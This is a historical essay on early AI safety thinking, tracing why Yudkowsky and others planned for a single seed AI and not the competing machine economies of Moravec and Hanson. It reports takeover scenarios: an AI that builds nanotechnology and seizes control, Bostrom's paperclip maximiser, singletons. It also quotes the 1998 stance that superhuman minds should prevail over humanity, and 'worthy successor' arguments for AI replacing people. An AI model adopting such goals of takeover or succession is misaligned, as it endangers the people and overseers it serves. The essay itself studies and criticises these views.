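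Yudkowsky soon broke his own rule. In *Singularity Analysis*, his 1998 contribution, he discussed life after the Singularity at length and answered Hanson, More, Bostrom and Vinge by name. He still said little about competition, and his view of morality helps to explain why. He thought that moral questions have true answers, and that a mind would drop arbitrary goals as it became more intelligent. He put the chance at 85 per cent that, at least for AIs humans could design, rational goals were certain to win beyond some level of intelligence. If all superhuman minds end up with the same goals, they have little to fight about, however many there are. His one scenario of Powers in conflict, which he had invented as a setting for a story, therefore starts from the possibility that there is more than one ultimate good.

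He also doubted that people could take over the world with a head start in technology, though he did not have the same doubt about a superhuman AI. In one of his scenarios, a group develops advanced nanotechnology far ahead of everybody else and takes control of the material world. He rated it "very slightly plausible", because he thought nanotechnology would be too hard to program for anyone to gain that much power alone.

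### A plan with many AIs and one winner

*The Plan to Singularity* involves a surprising number of AIs. Yudkowsky believed at the time that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. He wanted volunteers around the world to improve an open-source AI called Aicore, and companies to use it because it would make software cheaper to write. The AIs would pool what they learned, so that one person's word processor could pick up a useful trick from another's. In a later stage, which he called "ubiquitous AI", the world's public software would merge into one enormous program. He wasn't sure this stage would be good, and he saw no need to help bring it about.

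The earlier stages, including all these AIs, were meant to build up support for a seed AI called Elisson, "or other AI projects, if Elisson should fail". Other projects therefore appear in the plan as backups rather than competitors.

Once Elisson seemed able to surpass human intelligence, the Institute would quietly rent the best supercomputer it could get. Elisson would become more intelligent than any human and take charge of the effort. Using ordinary laboratory equipment in the Institute's basement, it would develop nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days. Tiny machines would then spread around the world until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky's account of these final days includes only one AI. His stated goal, "at least one transhuman" with enough power to prevent catastrophe, allowed for more, but he didn't think he needed them.

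Yudkowsky gave a few paragraphs to unemployment, Moravec's main subject. He warned that if AI raised productivity too quickly, it would cause mass unemployment in the economy of the time. He wanted to avoid speeding up the applications that would do this during the next ten years or so, and to encourage others, such as AI teachers, that would help people adapt. He had some ideas for economies that could absorb almost any rise in productivity, but would work on them only "if we have the spare time". If the Singularity took longer than ten years, he thought, economies would have to adjust.

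Yudkowsky set uploads aside because he thought they would come too late. For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and no other breakthrough came first:

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000 |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Even odds by 2010 or earlier |
| AI | 2020 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so anything that was going to save humanity had to come first. He thought a determined effort might bring AI forward by ten years, but that bringing uploading forward by thirty was basically impossible. He worried that the Institute's board might lose its nerve, stop all AI research and concentrate on uploading.

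This was probably the strongest reason anyone in the group gave for ignoring Hanson's scenario, and it had nothing to do with economics. Even if wages would fall as Hanson predicted, Yudkowsky thought the world would end, or a seed AI would save it, long before there were any uploads to pay. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before uploads but wrong about the deadline, since nobody had built nanotechnological weapons by 2010 or has built them since.

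The passages on unemployment and uploads do not name Moravec or Hanson. Vinge's name appears in "Vingean headbands", Yudkowsky's term for devices that would link a brain to a computer.

When the Institute opened, Yudkowsky added the note about a private team and one seed AI. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source. He believed better theory had made a seed AI cheaper to build, but kept the old plan as a fallback in case it proved harder than he hoped. In a few months he had gone from thinking no single project could build a mind to planning for one project to do it. But the many AIs in the old plan were everyday programs that would have helped along the way, and he had never planned for a lasting economy of independent machines.

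### One friendly mind

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took the danger of a badly designed AI much more seriously than he had in 1998. The document's roughly 280 pages cover how to build an AI that benefits people without harming them, and he wrote that humanity's future depended on getting this right. He expected solutions that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs to fail in the long run, and he thought it safest to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

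If an AI's goals depend on its designers, two laboratories can produce AIs with different goals. The number of AIs therefore matters more than it did when Yudkowsky expected all superhuman minds to agree. Yet he gave the subject little space. The chapter against thinking of AIs as if they were human includes about a page on "Anthropomorphic Capitalism", under the heading "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". About four later pages describe "The Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a computer network.

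In the opening pages, Yudkowsky acknowledged that people had very different futures in mind. One person might picture a human-level AI that runs a city's traffic lights, and another a superintelligence acting as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. He wanted a design that would be friendly in either job. The AI with the second job would be a singleton. Billions of other minds could live under it, but he didn't rely on competition among them to keep anybody safe.

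A later summary of *Creating Friendly AI* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, describes its subject as the design of friendly goal systems, which is a question about the inside of a single mind. Moravec had also wanted to build law into the companies he imagined, but he backed it up with voters, taxes, police clauses and a rule that made large firms split. In his chapter on policy, Yudkowsky opposes regulation and favours supporting selected projects.

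In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked this part of the Institute's thinking, calling it a fundamental error to overlook the political process. Yudkowsky had written that any regulations Congress adopted would probably be unworkable. He relied instead on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be best able to handle the problem. So he expected several projects, but he was considering which would succeed first, not how their AIs would coexist afterwards. Hibbard's criticism shows that politics was still under discussion in 2003, though he was defending democratic control of AI, not Moravec's machine economy.

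Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale for how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. In May 2004 its members discussed whether there should be one AI or more. Yudkowsky made his argument through a story about runners who carry messages. If several runners could merge into one big runner, it might survive many accidents that would stop them separately, but a society that had learned never to trust a single runner might still forbid them to merge. He had made the same point in 2002, when he argued that AI designers can build one big mind where humans would need a group.

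This is a good argument if all the runners want to deliver the same message. But Moravec's firms and Hanson's lawyers want different things, and people have checks and balances mainly because they don't trust one another's aims. Suppose a government asks two rival companies to audit each other's accounts. Merging them might produce one very capable auditor, but then no rival would be checking its accounts. Two AIs with the same flaw wouldn't be much of a check on each other either, so it matters whether their designers made their mistakes independently.

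### Bostrom keeps both pictures

Bostrom used Moravec's work mostly for its estimates of computing power. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, first published in 1998, he took Moravec's retina-based estimate of the human brain's computing power and added a higher estimate of his own. He also warned that Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, probably couldn't predict much beyond the next fifteen years. Vinge had also borrowed Moravec's hardware forecast in 1993, and neither writer used what Moravec had written about pensions, taxes or automated companies.

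Hanson's ideas had more influence on Bostrom. Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) surveyed ways humanity could die out or permanently lose its potential. These included a superintelligence with badly chosen goals and an upload that improves itself and takes over the world, but also the danger that evolution could gradually remove the things people value. In discussing this danger, Bostrom cited Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" for the possibility that colonists would use up the universe in a race to settle it.

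His next paper on AI, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), is closer to the Institute's view and cites *Creating Friendly AI*. In it he imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories for them. Other agents matter mainly as obstacles, which such a machine could kill, persuade or block.

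A year later he published "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), his fullest treatment of competing minds. In it he described two ways free competition could go wrong even if nobody attacked anyone.

In one scenario, uploads can buy parts of a mind. An upload that is slow at arithmetic buys a better arithmetic module, then does the same for planning, memory and conversation. Uploads that refuse to do this become less competitive and fall behind. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind work together, there may eventually be nobody left who experiences anything, even as the economy grows. In the other, the uploads remain conscious but stop having fun. Humans may have evolved to enjoy music, jokes and conversation partly because these show off a healthy, clever brain. If employers can inspect an upload's mind directly, it has no need to show off, and uploads that spend time on these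 activities lose work to those that don't.

Bostrom considered whether minds that value such things could survive without protection. They might save as hard as other minds and spend only a little on pleasure, but minds that spent nothing would still have some advantage. He concluded that under some conditions only a singleton could prevent this outcome. It could tax activities that merely help minds multiply and subsidise the ones that make life worth living, so that selection no longer worked against them. It would have to start before the fast-growing minds became too powerful to tax.

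Bostrom combined the two pictures in one argument. He took the competitive machine economy so seriously that he thought it might require a world with one decision-maker at the top. That decision-maker could be a seed AI, but "What Is a Singleton?" (2006) also lists a democratic world government and a dictatorship as possibilities, and suggests that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind.

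Much of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about a single AI that gains a decisive lead, but one chapter covers "multipolar scenarios", in which many machine minds compete and wages fall much as Hanson had predicted.

### Hanson finds new readers

Hanson kept publishing on machine economies throughout this period. Finney (2004) shared Hanson's essay "The Next Really Big Enormous Thing" with the Extropians' later mailing list. He had found it on the World Transhumanist Association's list, and it gave him a new argument for expecting explosive growth.

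He divided history into periods of steady growth and asked how long it took for the main thing that was growing to double in each:

| Period | What was growing | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | Size of the largest brains | 33 million years |
| Hunting | Number of humans | 225,000 years |
| Farming | Number of humans | 900 years |
| Industry | World economic output | About 15 years, heading for 6 |

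Each period was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. The three human periods also lasted a similar number of doublings, between seven and a half and a little over nine so far. If the pattern continued, a new period would begin within about seventy years, and the economy would then double every one or two weeks.

Hanson looked for something that could cause such a jump. Space colonies and new energy sources seemed unlikely causes, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. But about 70 per cent of world income pays for human labour, so machines that could replace workers would have an enormous effect. He still thought AI software might take centuries but expected uploads within about fifty years.

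The change could come with little warning. In his example, the world economy grows by 6 per cent in 2040, 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044 and 500 per cent in 2046. Wages would fall with the price of machines, as in his 1998 model, and anyone who waited to see the change might be too late to find another income.

Finney liked the essay but asked how uploads could do what computers had not. In 1998 Hanson had concluded that no single new technology was likely to push the whole economy into very fast growth, because the economy takes a long time to absorb even something as useful as the computer. The essay suggests that uploads would differ because factories could produce them as fast as the economy wanted, while computers mostly helped workers, whose numbers grow slowly. But a few growth periods are a weak basis for a forecast, especially when growth is measured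 by brain size in the first period and by money in the last.

At the end of the essay, Hanson referred readers to his 1998 growth model and to "If Uploads Come First", so members of the list in 2004 could still find the original argument. His exchange with Hughes about that argument appeared in 2007. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published his "Economics of the Singularity", which brought the subject to many readers who had never heard of the Extropians.

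### The debate of 2008 and the reading list

Late in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist James Miller and Carl Shulman joined as guests, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in person in 2011. The debate is strong evidence that the older picture was still under discussion. Hanson, its best-known defender, argued for it at length to Yudkowsky's own readers, and Yudkowsky thought his case worth weeks of replies.

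The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is also evidence that nobody had refuted the idea of many competing AIs. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky still hadn't clearly argued the key point, which was why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs and uploads, and why an unfriendly AI would use them for war instead of trade. Yudkowsky had answers, some of them good, but they depended on how fast the first AI improved, and the two men never agreed about that.

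A 2013 report by Yudkowsky, included in the volume that collects the debate, discusses Hanson's growth model. Yudkowsky found Hanson's results startling, but pointed out that Hanson had not tried to model an agent smarter than any existing human. He therefore treated the intelligence explosion as a different subject from a general speedup of the economy. The distinction is fair to both of them, and it meant that someone working on Yudkowsky's problem could accept all of Hanson's model without finding it useful.

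Members of LessWrong, the community website that Yudkowsky started in 2009, planned to write a joint paper on the Singularity. The LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity paper* sets out a draft structure and a list of useful works, which is a small sign of what new readers were given. The list includes Good, Vinge and Bostrom, along with twelve of Yudkowsky's blog posts. It omits Moravec and Hanson, even though most of those posts came from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Anyone who relied on the list would have read "Singletons Rule OK" without the posts it was answering.

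This has limited significance, because the members were collecting material to support an argument for an intelligence explosion, and people who do that often leave out the other side. They also included Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", so they were interested in competition between governments and laboratories before a superintelligence existed, but they left out what life among many machines would be like afterwards.

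### Discussed, but without a budget

The last of the three meanings fits best. People went on discussing the competitive machine economy, but those who first worked on AI safety did not plan for it. Yudkowsky's spending plans make this especially clear. He estimated that the work could start with about $100,000, and that $300,000 should be available to keep it going for at least three years. The money would pay for two programmers, one on Aicore and one on a new programming language. He listed technologies to soften AI's economic effects only among the things the Institute might sponsor with $100 million or more.

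But this meaning also implies that the older picture guided someone's work before 2000, and there is little sign that it did. Moravec's laboratory built robots that could navigate. Hanson published his upload essay while he was a doctoral student, and few economists took an interest in the growth model that followed. The Extropians printed and argued about both men's ideas, but they had no research programme on the taxes, laws or loans of a machine economy. When the Singularity Institute hired people to work on a single AI, none of them left paid work on the machine economy to do so.

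## Why the single-AI picture prevailed: the explanations tested

The people who founded AI safety knew about the predictions of a market of competing AIs and had not refuted them, but still planned around one program. Yudkowsky was committed to the seed AI for several years before he put human survival first, so the dates don't fit the obvious explanation, that the founders focused on single programs because they feared one might kill everybody.

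### Allegiance to the Singularity

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity, and that he would side with superhuman minds over people if he had to choose. He did not know what was ultimately good, but he thought a more intelligent mind would be better at discovering it and bringing it about, so creating one was the best goal for the time being. If that mind then exterminated people, he believed, it would have reasons so compelling that its victims would agree if they were intelligent enough to follow them.

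Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, described how he had reached this view. After discovering Vinge, he had been sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one of them. By September 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought their ethics ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He was willing to accept a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the whole human race. He reasoned that humanity would certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might at least die giving birth to something greater. He said his dedication would be about the same whether the chance of that outcome was zero or 90 per cent.

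Yudkowsky had already imagined the disaster that AI safety researchers now try to prevent, but he did not see it as a reason to change his plans. In July 1999 a member of the Extropians list, signing as "den Otter", called the seed AI suicidally reckless. Yudkowsky answered that asking him whether superintelligences would be benevolent was no better than flipping a coin. His hopes rested on the idea that altruism, in the sense of doing what is right, is the default for any intelligence, and that selfishness requires extra machinery.

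In the 1998 debate, by contrast, Bostrom had argued that a sufficiently intelligent being would keep the goals its makers gave it rather than rebel and adopt some worthy goal. This would hold even if its sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches. Bostrom couldn't see why anyone would build such a machine, but he mentioned that its makers might give it the wrong values by accident. Much of the later safety argument was therefore available to Yudkowsky when he declared his allegiance, but he did not adopt it.

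By December 2004 Yudkowsky had changed his mind. He wrote that what mattered was "the survival of humane life", and that somebody had to build a friendly AI before somebody else threw together a program that improved itself out of control. He admitted that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He partly blamed his parents and others, who had kept telling him that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought this was wrong about humans, and that defending himself against it had led him into the opposite mistake about machines.

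That message is already a recollection, and it doesn't quite match what he wrote in 1999, when he gave benevolence even odds rather than calling it inevitable.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, places the decisive moment around 2002 or soon after. While working on a science fiction story, he came to see intelligence as one of several processes that steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process can be aimed at anything, including something worthless. He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and left behind computers with no programs to run. He warned that he was unsure of the order of these events, or even the years, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. According to a summary of his essay from the day before, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, friendly AI began as a contingency plan, which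 let him give up his old views gradually.

Throughout these changes, he wanted a seed AI to get there first. Concern for human survival changed what he wanted the program to do, but not how many programs he expected to matter, so it can't be the reason he adopted the single-AI picture. It may well be why later recruits accepted the picture, since the Institute was warning of extinction by the time they arrived.

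### Did the arguments persuade people?

If the single-AI picture prevailed because its arguments persuaded people, some sceptics should have changed sides, or newcomers should have given the arguments as their reason for joining. None of the market writers changed sides. Hanson still thought a sudden takeover by one AI very unlikely after weeks of debate in 2008.

The evidence that futurists who had envisioned an economy of AIs respected the single-AI work is stronger than the evidence that they adopted its view. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Drexler and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Drexler wrote that the Institute had begun to fill one of the greatest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. He had also helped to design markets for computer programs, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two subjects. The work he praised concerned an AI's goals and would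 be useful whether there was one AI or many.

By 2008 at least one researcher outside the Institute shared its main assumption and expected one AI to decide the outcome. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, wrote that he wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible because it was likely to be the one that mattered. He rejected the Institute's strategy, and pointed out that Yudkowsky's was one small group among many and would probably not finish first.

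People who raised the possibility of several superhuman minds got short answers. Den Otter wanted a large group to upload at the same moment, creating several superintelligences that he thought would probably compromise. Yudkowsky replied that they might merge. In 2004 Justin Corwin, whose company A2I2 was trying to build AI, suggested that many projects might make the same breakthrough at about the same time, and that rivals might steal or copy his company's work. Yudkowsky called this the uncontrolled spread of a technology that could easily wipe out the world. He also said people liked to fantasize about twenty years of gradual economic development.

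He may have been right about the danger, but that doesn't mean there would be only one AI. How many AIs there would be got much less attention than how fast they would improve, so arguments about their number are unlikely to have won people over.

The audience was also sympathetic from the start. In July 1999 one list member complained that he and den Otter seemed to be in the minority because they wanted to enhance human intelligence instead of building AI, and that most people on the list worshipped Moravec and Minsky. So enthusiasm for AI was common before the Institute existed, but Moravec expected a solar system full of competing machines. The arguments probably persuaded some of those who joined later. It is impossible to judge how many, because most people who found them unconvincing stayed away and left no record.

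### Work for a small group

A dozen people with a little money can start writing a program, but they can't set a tax rate or decide who owns the world's robot companies. If this difference influenced the founders, we would expect them to have compared projects by cost and by what they could do themselves.

Yudkowsky reasoned in much this way. In a message of December 2002, which a reader quoted under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence. He would share all his ideas with them if somebody provided at least $100 million a year and solved the legal problems with the US Food and Drug Administration. But he thought too few people cared about human enhancement to support such projects, and computers kept getting faster in the meantime. He gave this as the reason the Singularity Institute was "for Artificial Intelligence".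 The message is good evidence because he wrote it at the time, though it is quoted here from a later discussion.

Yudkowsky had also thought about what would attract volunteers. In 1999 he told den Otter that a plan to turn a few people into gods would put everybody else off. He imagined the advertisement: help us develop nanotechnology, and we will conquer the world and crush you like bugs. *The Plan to Singularity* relied on a more attractive offer. Every true hacker, Yudkowsky wrote, wants to code an AI and save the world. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described another attraction, which was that Yudkowsky wanted to build a computer that could solve all the problems other Extropians were working on, in ageing, robots or virtual reality.

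Hanson also suggested that his readers change their investments, prepare the public to accept uploads, help develop new financial institutions, and speed up research so that the change would be less sudden. But most of these steps work only if very many people take part. A nurse who buys shares in a mutual fund protects only herself, and a market in future wages needs thousands of buyers and sellers before it can insure anyone.

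Moravec's proposed pension required a campaign for higher taxes, whereas a seed AI would need no legislation. His keenest readers, the Extropians, were poorly suited to run such a campaign because, according to Goertzel, the vast majority of them were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

However, a market can also be designed. Just two people, Miller and Drexler, had worked out rules for trade among programs in 1988. A small group could have built on their work by asking what rules would keep people safe among many AIs. The need for a manageable task is therefore a better explanation of why the founders wanted to build something than of why they wanted to build a single mind.

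### Which technology would come first

Yudkowsky's choice of AI fits the dates he expected. In July 1999 he gave nearly the same dates as in his later plan, with superhuman AI possible in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He added, however, that the average person would wait until 2060 to upload. Anyone who wanted everybody to upload together would therefore have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years, hold off AI for 40, and stop dictators from uploading themselves for 20.

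A few days later he gave a reason that didn't depend on exact dates. He thought turning a person into a superintelligence without destroying the personality would need help from a mind that was already superhuman. If so, AI would have to come first. He said he would trust an AI more than himself, because human minds did not evolve to survive changes to their basic design.

Hanson thought AI was very hard and wrote about uploads. He expected the upload era to end when AI could do the same work at a competitive hardware cost, or when people learned to redesign their own minds. Both men concentrated on the technology they expected first, and both said so at the time, which is strong evidence that the dates they expected influenced what they wrote about.

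But the dates explain only the preference for AI over uploads, not the expectation of a single AI. Moravec's companies also ran on AI, and Hanson's growth model works for any machine that can do a person's job.

Yudkowsky had also chosen his project before he worked out a timetable. He recalled in 1998 that when he read Vinge's sentence about the Singularity, he knew almost at once how he would spend the rest of his life. His T-shirts said "Singularity 2005", which he described as a target, not a prediction. This commitment gave him a motive to conclude that his project would come first.

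### Successors as heirs

People who want to prevent a catastrophe may overlook a predicted future if the people predicting it don't describe it as a catastrophe. Moravec wrote with obvious pleasure about the replacement of humanity. In 1993 he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new, depending on one's point of view.

In this view, intelligent machines would be humanity's heirs. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and few regard a world run by their children as a catastrophe. If thinking machines are our children, human extinction is more like the death of an old woman with thriving grandchildren than like a massacre. Moravec used the same comparison in the title of his 1994 essay, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

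Moravec objected to plans that would keep machines in service forever. In a passage that a reader quoted in the 2008 discussion, he called Drexler's speculations "absurdly anthropocentric". Drexler had imagined machines millions of times more intelligent than people that existed only to keep people in luxury. Moravec regretted how much potential this would waste. In his own vision, robots on Earth enjoy serving people, but he expected the free machines in space to have the more important future.

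The writer Mark Dery asked Moravec in 1993 about the social and economic effects of robots. As Goertzel retells it, Moravec called these effects "largely irrelevant", because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Moravec had proposed a pension for the whole human race, but he also said that its economics hardly mattered in the long run. Goertzel found the exchange disturbing, although he thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

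Minsky published "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" in *Scientific American* in 1994. He answered yes, but said the robots would be our children. He expected people to replace failing parts of their brains with better artificial ones, so some of the heirs would have started life as humans. He wrote that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the course of evolution, and that it is our job to make sure their efforts were not wasted.

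Hanson was optimistic for a different reason. He argued that accepting uploads could "make almost everyone better off", including people who never uploaded, if they owned a suitable share of the world's capital. Readers could accept this argument without regarding uploads as their children. His uploads could also be called heirs more literally than Moravec's robots, since each begins with a particular person's memories and values.

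An inheritance is worth something to the dead only if they had something worth passing on and the heir keeps it. If a composer leaves her unpublished manuscripts to a paper mill that pulps them, the mill is her legal heir, but none of her music survives. A machine civilisation might likewise keep our physics and factories but have no use for music or friendship, and perhaps it would have no experiences at all. Children resemble their parents because they inherit their parents' genes and are raised by them for years. Machines will resemble us only in the ways their designers make them, and only for as long as competition allows it. Moravec himself expected competition to strip a human mind of whatever was not useful enough to justify the resources it consumed.

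How the machine heirs take over also matters. Many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from his victim, even if he would use the money well. The long retirement Moravec imagined for humans partly answers this objection, because people could live out their lives in comfort, but the objection would still hold if machines killed people who wanted to go on living.

Each human generation brings up the next and can argue with it for decades. People would have much less influence over machines that went through a thousand years of cultural change in one year. This difference weakens one argument that can defend succession, which is that human values change anyway and a Roman senator might be appalled by his modern descendants.

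This old disagreement is now public. In June 2025 the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella held a meeting in San Francisco called "Worthy Successor". He uses the phrase for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He wants people to work out first which qualities it should have, and consciousness is one of them. As of 2026 no accepted test for machine consciousness exists, so nobody could be sure that a proposed successor had it.

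The computer scientist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession was inevitable. He argued that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. People could then be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified by them as strangers. But inevitability wouldn't make succession good. If people can still influence what their successors value, it matters a great deal whether they approve of the first candidate to succeed them.

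Kulveit, who had warned of gradual disempowerment, suggested in October 2025 that such views spread partly because they comfort people. Someone who helps to build a dangerous technology may feel better if they believe its taking over would be a kind of progress. This could explain why the idea is popular among AI developers, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

The market writers' cheerful tone can't explain the founders' original choice, because in 1998 Yudkowsky was at least as calm about extinction as Moravec. The Extropians also saw trouble in futures without a single AI. When Finney and Hanson (1998) discussed how fast progress might become, Finney feared a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back. He warned that such strain often ends catastrophically, but nobody started a project to address this worry.

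After 2001 the difference in tone mattered. The Institute asked for help to prevent a disaster, while Hanson's essay advised people to diversify their savings. Somebody who wanted to save the world would naturally have chosen the Institute. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson objected to having his future described as a nightmare, so he was unlikely to recruit people by frightening them.

### One institute and no rival

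An organisation can sustain interest in an idea after the first excitement has passed, because it pays people to work on the idea and gives supporters somewhere to send money. *The Plan to Singularity* lists both among the reasons for founding an institute. Yudkowsky wanted to start with one or two full-time programmers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He hoped for money from Silicon Valley millionaires, because even charities that ask the public for small donations typically get 80 per cent of their funding from a few large donors.

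The effects were still visible when the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book in which Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the takeoff. It printed Hanson's side in full, so it clearly wasn't hiding the rival view. But because Hanson had no organisation of his own, his case reached many new readers through a book published by his opponent's organisation.

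The Singularity Institute can't explain why Yudkowsky chose the seed AI, since he proposed the Institute in order to build one. Having an organisation was also not enough to make a vision prevail. The Extropy Institute published work by Moravec and Hanson, held conferences and ran a busy mailing list. Its magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997, far more than the Singularity Institute had staff or donors in 2000. Yet the Extropy Institute never developed a programme of work on the machine economy. It promoted many technologies and did not depend on finishing any of them.

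Chislenko might have started such a programme. In his comment for the 1998 debate, he called for research on multi-agent systems, contracts and secure communication to bring about his free market of minds. He hoped that others would join him. He died in mid-2000, around the time Yudkowsky and his colleagues founded the Singularity Institute. His programme might have failed anyway, but the lack of a rival organisation may have been partly bad luck.

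### A ruler to end the competition

Someone who accepts the selection argument may want a singleton because competition looks harsh, which is how Bostrom reasoned in his 2004 paper. If this reasoning had inspired the founders, their early plans should mention the harshness of markets, but they don't. Yudkowsky wanted one powerful mind mainly to prevent a war fought with nanotechnology. In 2004 he feared the spread of AI because any one project might destroy the world, not because honest competition would slowly erode human values. Bostrom's argument gave people who already expected a single AI another reason to want one, but it came too late to explain their choice.

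### How the explanations compare

The table ranks the six explanations by how well statements from the time support them. Later recollections count for less, especially because Yudkowsky distrusted his own memory of these years.

| Rank | Explanation | Best evidence from the time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gave a small group something to do | Yudkowsky's reasons in 2002 for not pursuing human enhancement | The group could have designed rules for many AIs |
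| 2 | It had an organisation | The reasons for founding an institute, written in 1999 and 2000 | The organisation came after the choice |
| 3 | AI seemed nearer than uploads | The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1999 | Early AI could still mean many AIs |
| 4 | The arguments persuaded people | Praise in 2001 and Legg's comment in 2008 | No market writer changed sides |
| 5 | The market futures did not sound like disasters | Moravec's and Hanson's own words | In 1998 Yudkowsky was not alarmed either |
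| 6 | A singleton would end harsh competition | Bostrom's paper of 2004 | It came too late |

The top two explanations work best together. The need for a manageable task helps explain why the founders began, and the Institute explains why the work continued after they had changed their minds about nearly everything else. They dropped open source, the nanotechnology deadline and the belief that superhuman minds would be ethical, but kept the plan for a single AI.

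None of the six explanations fully accounts for why the founders expected one mind instead of several. Yudkowsky may have started with this assumption rather than reasoned his way to it. He first pictured a program that rewrites itself, and a story about one program's progress has no obvious place for competitors. This is a guess about one man's thinking, but most of the surviving evidence comes from him. The Institute's early donors and volunteers left much less evidence, and some may have had quite different reasons.
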